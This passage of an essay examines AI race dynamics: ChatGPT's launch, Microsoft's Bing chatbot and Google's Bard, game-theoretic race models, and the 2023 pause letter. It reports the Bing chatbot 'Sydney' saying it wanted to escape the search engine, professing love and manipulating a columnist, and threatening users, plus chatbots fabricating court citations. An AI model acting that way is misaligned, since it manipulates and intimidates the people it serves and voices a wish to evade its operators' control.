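OpenAI got most of the benefit of what was learned. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the rival company Hugging Face, told Mims that competitors without access to such real conversations had to spend up to millions of dollars on worse data. He still partly defended the experiment, because he expected "a lot of harms" and thought it better that people know they are coming. He also preferred that Microsoft run it rather than a start-up, because Microsoft would at least respond to bad press. That is a fair case for letting people see what the technology can do, but a demonstration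 to far fewer people would have served the same purpose.

### Did the launch speed up what came next?

The last two steps of OpenAI's argument are about time, so they depend on how the launch affected when stronger models arrived. If that date was fixed, showing people a weaker model first could only give them longer to prepare. OpenAI's original plan gives a rough measure of the gain, since under it the public would have met GPT-4 early in 2023 with no introduction. The November launch gave people almost four months to get used to a weaker model first, which was a real gain, though a small one for a school system or a parliament.

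But the release dates of later models were not fixed. By early 2023 Microsoft had agreed to put $10 billion into OpenAI, Google was fast-tracking its products, Baidu in China was preparing a chatbot and Anthropic was reportedly seeking $300 million. The launch can't have hastened GPT-4 much, because it was almost finished, and rivals already had chatbots in their laboratories. But it almost certainly brought forward the release of those chatbots and the funding for their successors. Nobody can say how many months sooner stronger systems arrived as a result. Still, OpenAI had said that this kind of effect would make it reconsider its policy, but the company kept to it.

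Toner raised the same issue in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where she worked, published it in October 2023, while she was still on OpenAI's board. The paper deals with "costly signals", statements or actions that will harm the sender if it fails to follow through. Governments can believe such signals more readily than promises that can be broken without consequence.

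One of the paper's case studies compares OpenAI with Anthropic. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it also published a long account of the model's risks, which could have signalled a commitment to safety. The paper argues that the launch of ChatGPT overshadowed that signal by pushing competitors to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. It presumes that OpenAI saw no need for detailed safety testing of ChatGPT because GPT-3.5 was already in wide use. Anthropic had held Claude back until another company released something similar, giving up revenue to avoid "the frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

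Altman objected to the paper in an email to colleagues, which The New York Times saw. Al-Sibai describes the email in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI over a data breach, and Altman thought the paper put the company at risk. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work on policy. In the email as reported, Altman does not dispute what the paper says about the race, though a chief executive may reasonably mind when a director publicly praises a competitor. Toner says that Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed. The board dismissed him that November, he returned within days, and she left. She has since said that the press overstated the paper's role in these events.

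In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had held Claude back for fear of starting an arms race, that waiting lost it the lead among consumers, and that "probably the world gained a few months". This estimate makes his company look good and depends on Claude causing the same stir as ChatGPT. Claude might not have done so, since the chatbot that Meta released earlier in 2022 did not start a race and OpenAI's own staff expected little from ChatGPT. Even if Amodei is right, Anthropic gained about as little time as OpenAI had with GPT-2.

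### Which harms came

The harms OpenAI expected did appear, and they involved known kinds of failure. Lawyers have included the chatbot's fabrications in court filings, students hand in essays it wrote, and fraudsters use it to write spam and scams. Heaven mentions users who got the chatbot to write code for stealing credit card numbers.

No one has confirmed or refuted Kidd's larger fear that a biased chatbot could reshape opinion across the world. A slow shift in the beliefs of hundreds of millions of people would be hard to detect.

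Privacy got less attention before the launch than false answers did, but four months later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, on privacy grounds, to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI also seems to have given little thought to how attached people might become to the chatbot. The Verge reports that two early testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day, and the team later took the daily use in that trial as a sign that the product might last. By early 2023 people were using ChatGPT for makeshift therapy. Families have since sued over deaths they link to long conversations with chatbots.

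## Bing's chatbot, Google's Bard and the argument from competition

On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing. Its built-in chatbot searched the web and answered in ordinary sentences, with links to its sources. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until March. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the audience that "a race starts today", according to Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. Fortune (2023) quotes his remark to The Verge about Google, which dominates search: "I want people to know that we made them dance."

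Microsoft had felt behind in AI for years. In a 2019 email, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella and Bill Gates that rivals' progress in AI had him "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024). Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. It had less to lose than Google from a chatbot that went wrong. The Associated Press noted in the Arizona Daily Star that Bing was a distant second in many markets and a fraction of Microsoft's business, while Google made its money from search advertising.

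### Bing's first ten days

Microsoft gave users access gradually, from a waiting list. Within days, some of them were publishing alarming conversations with the chatbot. Bing compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married.

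After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of ratings for the AI's answers were positive, but that chats of 15 or more questions could go wrong. The company thought long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per chat and 50 per day. According to the South China Morning Post, it soon raised the limits to six and 60.

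Microsoft tested the chatbot before release. Its document *The new Bing* (2023) describes work on GPT-4 that began in late summer 2022. Experts deliberately tried to provoke failures, first in the model alone and then in the finished product. The company also used a program to simulate users in test conversations and GPT-4 to score the results. It measured harmful answers, unsupported answers and successful jailbreaks. The document lists no measure of how the chatbot's tone changed over a long conversation, and Microsoft says it learned about that problem from the public preview.

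Scott told Roose that such behaviour was "impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney on users in India since late 2020. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that one of these users, Deepa Gupta, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that Sydney had turned rude and, when threatened with a report, had replied "You are alone and powerless." That version used earlier models, and Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, though they closely resemble what Roose saw. Microsoft did not comment on the exchange, so it is unclear whether the complaint reached the Bing team.

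More weeks of the same tests would probably have helped little. Microsoft could have reduced the risk more by capping the length of chats, which required no change to the model. It could have launched with a limit of five exchanges per chat and raised it as evidence came in. The release was at least easy to correct, since Microsoft hosted the chatbot itself.

### Google hurries Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. An advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. On 8 February Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value, and its shares fell by as much as 9%. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger attributed the fall to the error and to a disappointing company event that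 added to worries about Google losing ground to Microsoft. Investors were reacting to both Google's carelessness and its slowness, and its managers could not tell from the share price which mattered more.

Google's staff harshly criticized the announcement. Business Insider quotes a post from an internal forum: "Rushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market's fear about us."

Google employees then tested Bard for another six weeks before the company opened it to the public. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, reports that one employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch".

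Google scored its products for readiness in several categories. In December Jen Gennai, who led its responsible innovation group, told her staff that child safety still needed a score of 100%, but that "fairness", meaning the reduction of bias, might need only 80 or 85%. In March two of her reviewers submitted a risk evaluation. According to a New York Times report, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, they recommended blocking Bard's release, and Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She disputes this, saying that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to launch an experiment, and that she corrected their assumptions and added risks to the list. A group of senior leaders from product, research and business then approved a limited launch, and Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

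According to both accounts, the people who had assessed the danger had no power to stop the release. Google replied that it had kept the launch small because of these debates, and some employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors.

Almost a year before the Bing chatbot launched, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had also warned that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment "about things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".

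### The race to the precipice

Schillace's email is a blunt version of the argument from competition, which is that a company has to give up caution if a less careful rival would otherwise beat it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had modelled this argument mathematically ten years earlier.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

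Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. The limit follows in four steps:

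1. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the rival must make up the gap by cutting precautions, so its own safety has to be below s − D.
2. If it does this, it wins, and its AI works with a probability just under s − D. Success is worth 1, so undercutting is worth just under s − D.
3. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the rival.
4. The rival therefore gains nothing by undercutting as long as s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

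The leader goes up to this limit and chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, against 0.3 for staying behind. With enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, because the rival gets 0.8 if the leader succeeds and slightly less from undercutting it. Neither team's capability has changed, but the risk falls from 60% to zero because the rival minds losing less.

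### More teams, and more information

The paper also works out the average risk when chance decides each team's capability. If capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and enmity is 0.5, its formulas give these risks:

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
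| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in all three rows. It always does so when teams know nobody's capability or everyone's, unless the risk is zero anyway. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

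Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team in that position must weigh the slightly better odds it gets from cutting precautions against the safety it would certainly lose if it was going to win anyway. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. Whether it is better for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's other parameters. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams would need for any agreement to slow down.

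The model fits some of what happened in 2023. Google had been cautious with its chatbots while it seemed comfortably ahead, and its managers learned from ChatGPT's success that the lead was small or gone. But the disaster in the model ends everything for everyone, which makes it a different kind of failure from a chatbot insulting a columnist. The formulas also depend on invented scales, since nobody can measure a company's enmity or say what a safety level of 0.4 would look like in a laboratory. The model is still useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk.

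### What the model leaves out

Microsoft had the lead that Schillace thought decisive, about six weeks, but it did not win the search market, so it is a simplification to say that the first team wins everything and keeps it. Oreskovic (2023), in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*, reported that Nadella, testifying in an antitrust case that October, described Google's power over search as almost inescapable. Nadella later attributed his challenge to Google to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). When a head start is worth less than companies think, they gain very little from the risks they take to get it.

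The model also omits liability, so a disaster harms the team that caused it no more than anyone else. If that team also had to pay a penalty worth half the value of winning, undercutting would be less attractive. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, which would cut the risk from 60% to 20%. The penalty only works if the company and the courts survive the accident, so it would suit bad diving advice better than the catastrophe the model was built for.

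An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that AI developers form a mutual insurance company, which would give each of them a financial reason to police the others.

Customers may punish a careless firm before any court does. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race over many rounds in which firms share a market in proportion to their speed, but a firm caught ignoring safety gets nothing. An unsafe firm that moves one and a half times as fast as a safe rival would get 60% of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first, that gain disappears if the chance of being caught is more than one in six.

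However, competition for a good reputation can improve the kinds of safety that customers notice while doing nothing for the rest. A customer who pays for a reliable chatbot will notice invented facts and may leave. The same customer has little reason to leave over spam that someone else writes with the chatbot, and may never hear of a security weakness.

Who bears the risk matters just as much. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a similar race in steps, but in its model cutting corners endangers only the player who does it. That player has a selfish reason to be careful, even without liability or customers. With Bing and Bard, the companies chose how much testing to do, but users were exposed to the results.

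Governments appear in the model only if they are running teams of their own. Real governments can also change the game, for example by imposing one safety level on every company in their territory, though not on companies abroad. (Rivalry with China later became the usual American reason for not slowing down.)

### Races that go on for years

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. Real companies watch one another and respond, which can make restraint easier. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

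*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange. In its model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop for good, and each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is small compared with the profits, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is large, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point. If they find out slowly, both can keep racing indefinitely, because a firm that stops first falls behind before its rival follows. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, both always race until the disaster comes.

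Their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), assumes that firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate, and that danger arises only when AI gets ahead of safety. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race, and safety research advances half as fast as AI can. If the firms kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 5% a year without danger. Racing adds 5 percentage points to annual growth, so if getting ahead of safety carries a constant annual hazard above 5%, both firms do better by holding back together.

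Each firm is still tempted to break away and take business from the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

This reverses the older result that, in a single contest, knowing a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners. In a long contest, firms that can see each other's progress can respond to cheating, which makes cheating less attractive. Restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide what its newest models do for some time before releasing them. According to *Racing to Ruin*, however, somewhat faster detection can make things worse at first when trust is moderate, because each firm waits to see the other stop before stopping itself.

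*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the gap between racing and a common rule. Its model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
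| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's baseline, arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25% to a laboratory because it gets money earlier, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the market, for a total of 2.75%. With three laboratories, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it will accept a month's delay only if this reduces the danger by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, no laboratory gains on the others and all the danger counts, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

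In this model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that slows every laboratory, because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% would lower the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because racing laboratories would respond by speeding up.

The percentages are illustrative. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the value of a head start so that laboratories in the model would race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real laboratories behave this way. The split between causes also depends on the order in which one removes them. Competition for the prize explains about 91% of the extra risk if one removes it first, and about 39% if one first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates.

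### Evidence that competition shortens safety work

Google's decisions before and after ChatGPT offer the best natural comparison. In 2020 Google judged Meena, a chatbot similar to Bard, too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. After ChatGPT came out, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told research and safety executives that releasing AI was the company's priority and that they should fast-track AI projects. The technology still made things up. The biggest changes were the competition and the discovery that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes.

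Meta showed signs of the same pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), drawing on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees, reported that Meta staff were circulating memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. In 2024, similar accounts came out of OpenAI about the testing of its GPT-4o model.

These reports are weakened by their sourcing, since people who lost an internal argument are more likely to call a journalist. Some of the facts also fit other explanations. Microsoft began breaking up one of its largest technology ethics teams in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and laid off the rest in March 2023. The company says hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Google's responsible AI team lost at least three people in January 2023, but as part of cuts that affected about 12,000 people across the company. Tay went wrong in 2016,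 when it had no rival, so companies can be careless without competition.

The Bing launch is only moderate evidence for the argument from competition. Microsoft tested for months, and nobody has shown that it cancelled a test to save time. The staff accounts suggest that people raised concerns and executives went ahead anyway. If that is typical, competition mainly affects what companies do with test results, so measuring the length of testing would miss most of its effect.

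Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tried to observe the behaviour directly. They paired 338 people for races of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose either a safe move, which moved them one step, or an unsafe move, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money. Every unsafe move also increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

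Neither of the predictions the researchers had registered in advance was confirmed. People took as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Looking through the data afterwards, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis.

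The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. The experiment also had no group that played alone, so it can't show that competition caused the risk-taking. It does suggest that people copy a rival's recklessness, at least when the stakes are small and the danger is to themselves.

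### Does talk of a race help to create one?

Critics of race language make two separate charges: that it brings about the behaviour it describes, and that it gives companies an excuse.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, makes the first charge about countries and companies that race to build AI as capable as people. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it may be against a side's own interest. They also think people overestimate the benefits of winning.

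Who is right depends on which game the companies are in. In a true prisoner's dilemma, talk changes nothing, because each company would race even if it trusted the others completely. But Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer to pause if everyone else did. If they meant it, they are in the other kind of game, where each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In that game, a chief executive who announces a race gives his rivals a reason to join it. In the first model, with a lead of 0.2, talk that raised enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 would increase the risk of disaster from zero to 60%.

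The events of February 2023 support the charge in part. Nadella said openly that he wanted to make Google respond, and Google announced Bard a day before his event. But Google had declared its "code red" in December 2022, and Scott had sent his worried email in 2019, so the fear of falling behind existed before the speeches. Banning the word "race" would not have removed that fear, and refusing to discuss competition would have made it harder to design rules that account for it.

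The second charge is that the argument makes it easy to conclude that nobody is to blame, because in the mathematics every team is giving its best reply to the others. Real companies have more choice. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 and lost customers as a result. Microsoft chose to start the contest in search, so it can hardly claim that the contest was forced on it. Competition explains why Google's leaders wanted Bard out quickly, but it did not require them to keep the risk reviewers out of the decision.

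Outsiders often can't check whether a race is as close as a company says. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Something similar happened inside Google in 2023. Employees told Bloomberg that the company had isolated the teams building AI features and restricted the internal forums where staff used to voice doubts.

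## The 2023 letter for a six-month pause and the argument from precaution

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote it after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter is dated 22 March, but it drew public attention from 28 March, after someone shared it on social media ahead of schedule.

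The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". It wanted a pause that covered every important developer and that outsiders could verify. If the companies did not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose one. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm caused by AI.

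OpenAI had written a month earlier that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems. FLI quoted this and replied, "That point is now."

FLI explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would apply to training, not to products already released, so ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 would all have stayed available. The letter therefore offered little to someone who thought ChatGPT had come out too early. It was meant to prevent the next such release by pausing the training needed for it.

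Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI suggested measuring power by the computation used in training. This could have worked in principle, but OpenAI had not disclosed the figure for GPT-4.

The signatories included Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk, whose foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the early list included false entries for Xi Jinping and for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and FLI then began verifying names. FLI's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

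### Why people signed

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, asked early signatories for their reasons. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Some wanted to alert regulators or the public, while others hoped to help the companies. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that slows down alone may lose to its rivals.

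They shared a dislike of the speed. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not just build one and let the public try it. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand said that software developers normally release, watch and revise, but that with AI there might be "only one shot at getting something right". Their more immediate worries included misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and people growing attached to chatbots.

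Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, and all had signed early, so the study can't show what tens of thousands of later signatories believed. It is still good evidence that signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with its plan. Some interviewees wanted nearly the reverse. Rosman would have restricted public access to the largest models, while Barto wanted strong regulation of industry that left research alone. FLI's pause would have stopped the largest training runs, including those for research, and left public access as it was.

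### Objections from several directions

LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep learning team, responded to the letter in an online discussion in April 2023. LeCun was willing to regulate products that reach the public but saw no sense in regulating research and development, because that would hold back the knowledge needed to make AI safer. Ng argued that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that halting technologies they did not understand would be terrible policy. LeCun's view on research was close to that of Barto, who had signed the letter.

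Other critics thought FLI was worried about the wrong things. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* to the FLI letter, which had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. They accused FLI of exaggerating what the systems could do and distracting people from harm already under way: exploited workers, the taking of other people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few companies. They also thought that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" shift responsibility from the builders to the machine. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted the people most affected to have a say.

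FLI replied that it cared about present harms too and had supported laws against them. The letter does mention propaganda, job losses and liability. But Gebru and colleagues were right that the pause itself would have done nothing for, say, an artist whose work was already in a training set. Their charge of exaggeration now looks weaker, because OpenAI has since built models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. FLI was right to expect much more capable systems.

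Some critics also suspected the signatories' motives. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that the pause would mainly hold back OpenAI while other companies, including some that employed signatories, caught up. FLI thought six months was too short for that. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, which is a reason to doubt his motives but little reason to doubt those of the professors who signed.

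A few people thought six months was far too short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. In Time magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by military means if necessary. One signatory, the software researcher James Koppel, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that it would wipe out humanity.

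### What the laboratories did

No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though he thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI did not say until May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. It may therefore have spent the six months without a training run of the kind FLI opposed, but if so, it was following its own schedule, and outsiders had no way to check.

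Google went ahead with training a new model, Gemini, which it announced in May 2023. In December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it had used.

The companies were more willing to talk about the danger than to pause. On 30 May Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The statement did not commit them to any action. In July seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, promised the White House to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release. The promise was voluntary and set no limit on training.

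Reiner thought the letter had slowed the companies somewhat, but he admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have gone without it.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

FLI argued from precaution that it is better to wait until the risks are understood, because nobody can predict what a much stronger model will do, some of the possible harms are irreversible, and a few months' delay is a small loss by comparison.

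The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Governments adopted a weak form of it at a 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under the Rio Declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The declaration doesn't require anyone to stop an activity, and someone still has to judge whether a measure is cost-effective.

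The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A group of scientists and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 wrote that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear that burden. FLI likewise wrote that powerful AI should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Regulators already require something similar for new medicines.

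Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection to the argument from precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Delay also has risks, so a rule against taking any unproven risk forbids delay as well as action. If a regulator holds back a drug until its safety is certain, patients may die whom the drug would have saved. A pause in AI might likewise postpone medical advances or give the lead to a less careful developer, and nobody could prove beforehand that it wouldn't. Sunstein argued that people miss this because they look at only some of the risks.

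Sunstein's objection defeats the strong form of the precautionary principle as a general rule. It doesn't show that all risks deserve equal treatment, and he supported a narrower principle for catastrophes that accounts for the costs of precautions. Unlike extinction, a six-month pause is reversible, because a laboratory can restart a training run. But some harms from delay are also irreversible, such as the death of a patient waiting for a treatment, so deciding whether to pause requires calculating the harms on both sides.

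### What a delay is worth

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A company can release an AI system now, for two periods, or wait one period and then decide whether to release it. Society gains a benefit B in each period the system is available. The system has probability p of being dangerous, in which case releasing it causes an irreversible loss L. If the system is dangerous and the company waits, the company discovers the danger with probability q and never releases the system.

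1. Releasing now is worth 2B − pL.
2. If the company waits, it discovers a danger with probability pq, so it goes on to release with probability 1 − pq and earns B once.
3. A danger exists but stays hidden with probability p(1 − q), so waiting is worth B(1 − pq) − p(1 − q)L.
4. Subtracting the first value from the second shows that waiting is better when pqL is greater than B(1 + pq).

The left side is the expected loss that waiting prevents. The right side is the benefit lost by waiting, which is one period's B for certain and a second B if the company discovers a danger and cancels the release.

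If B is 10, p is 0.05 and L is 400, releasing now is worth zero, because the expected loss of 20 cancels the benefit of 20. Waiting is better if q is above about 0.51. Waiting is worth 9.5 if it would reveal every danger and −10 if it would reveal none, because in that case the company takes the same risk later for half the benefit.

Two people can therefore agree on how likely and how bad a disaster would be and still disagree about a pause, because one of them expects researchers to learn something during it. LeCun believed that halting research would also halt the learning. OpenAI's case for learning by releasing models also implies a low q for any period without releases. FLI's case needed a high q, but FLI conceded in its answers to critics that the work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It mainly hoped that the competing companies would use the pause to agree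 on how to proceed more safely.

Researchers would probably learn more from a delay in release than from a delay in training. Before a finished model is released, testers can attack it and staff can use it under supervision. During a pause in training, researchers can study only older models. This counts against the form of pause FLI chose, although a pause in training does avoid the danger that someone steals a finished model or that it causes harm inside the company.

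The best choice also depends on L, the size of the loss. With L at 200, waiting is never worth it, even if it would reveal every danger. With L at 4,000, waiting and then releasing beats immediate release once q passes 0.05, but it is still worse than never releasing, which is worth zero, unless q is above 0.95. Someone who believes the stakes are that high has no reason to want a pause that ends on a fixed date. Yudkowsky's and Koppel's positions follow more naturally from that belief than FLI's does.

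### An economic model of going slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out a much fuller version of the problem. The two MIT economists describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. They make these main assumptions:

- The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. At first nobody knows whether one is coming.
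- The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.
- After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.
- The longer no disaster happens, the less people expect one, and they learn this equally fast however many sectors use the technology.

A sector should then switch to the new technology once the extra output from doing so exceeds μ × λ × η × the long-run loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back.

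In their worked example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Their formula then gives these optimal paths, provided no disaster happens:

| Years from the start | Belief that a disaster is coming | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, at 3.8% growth |
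|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

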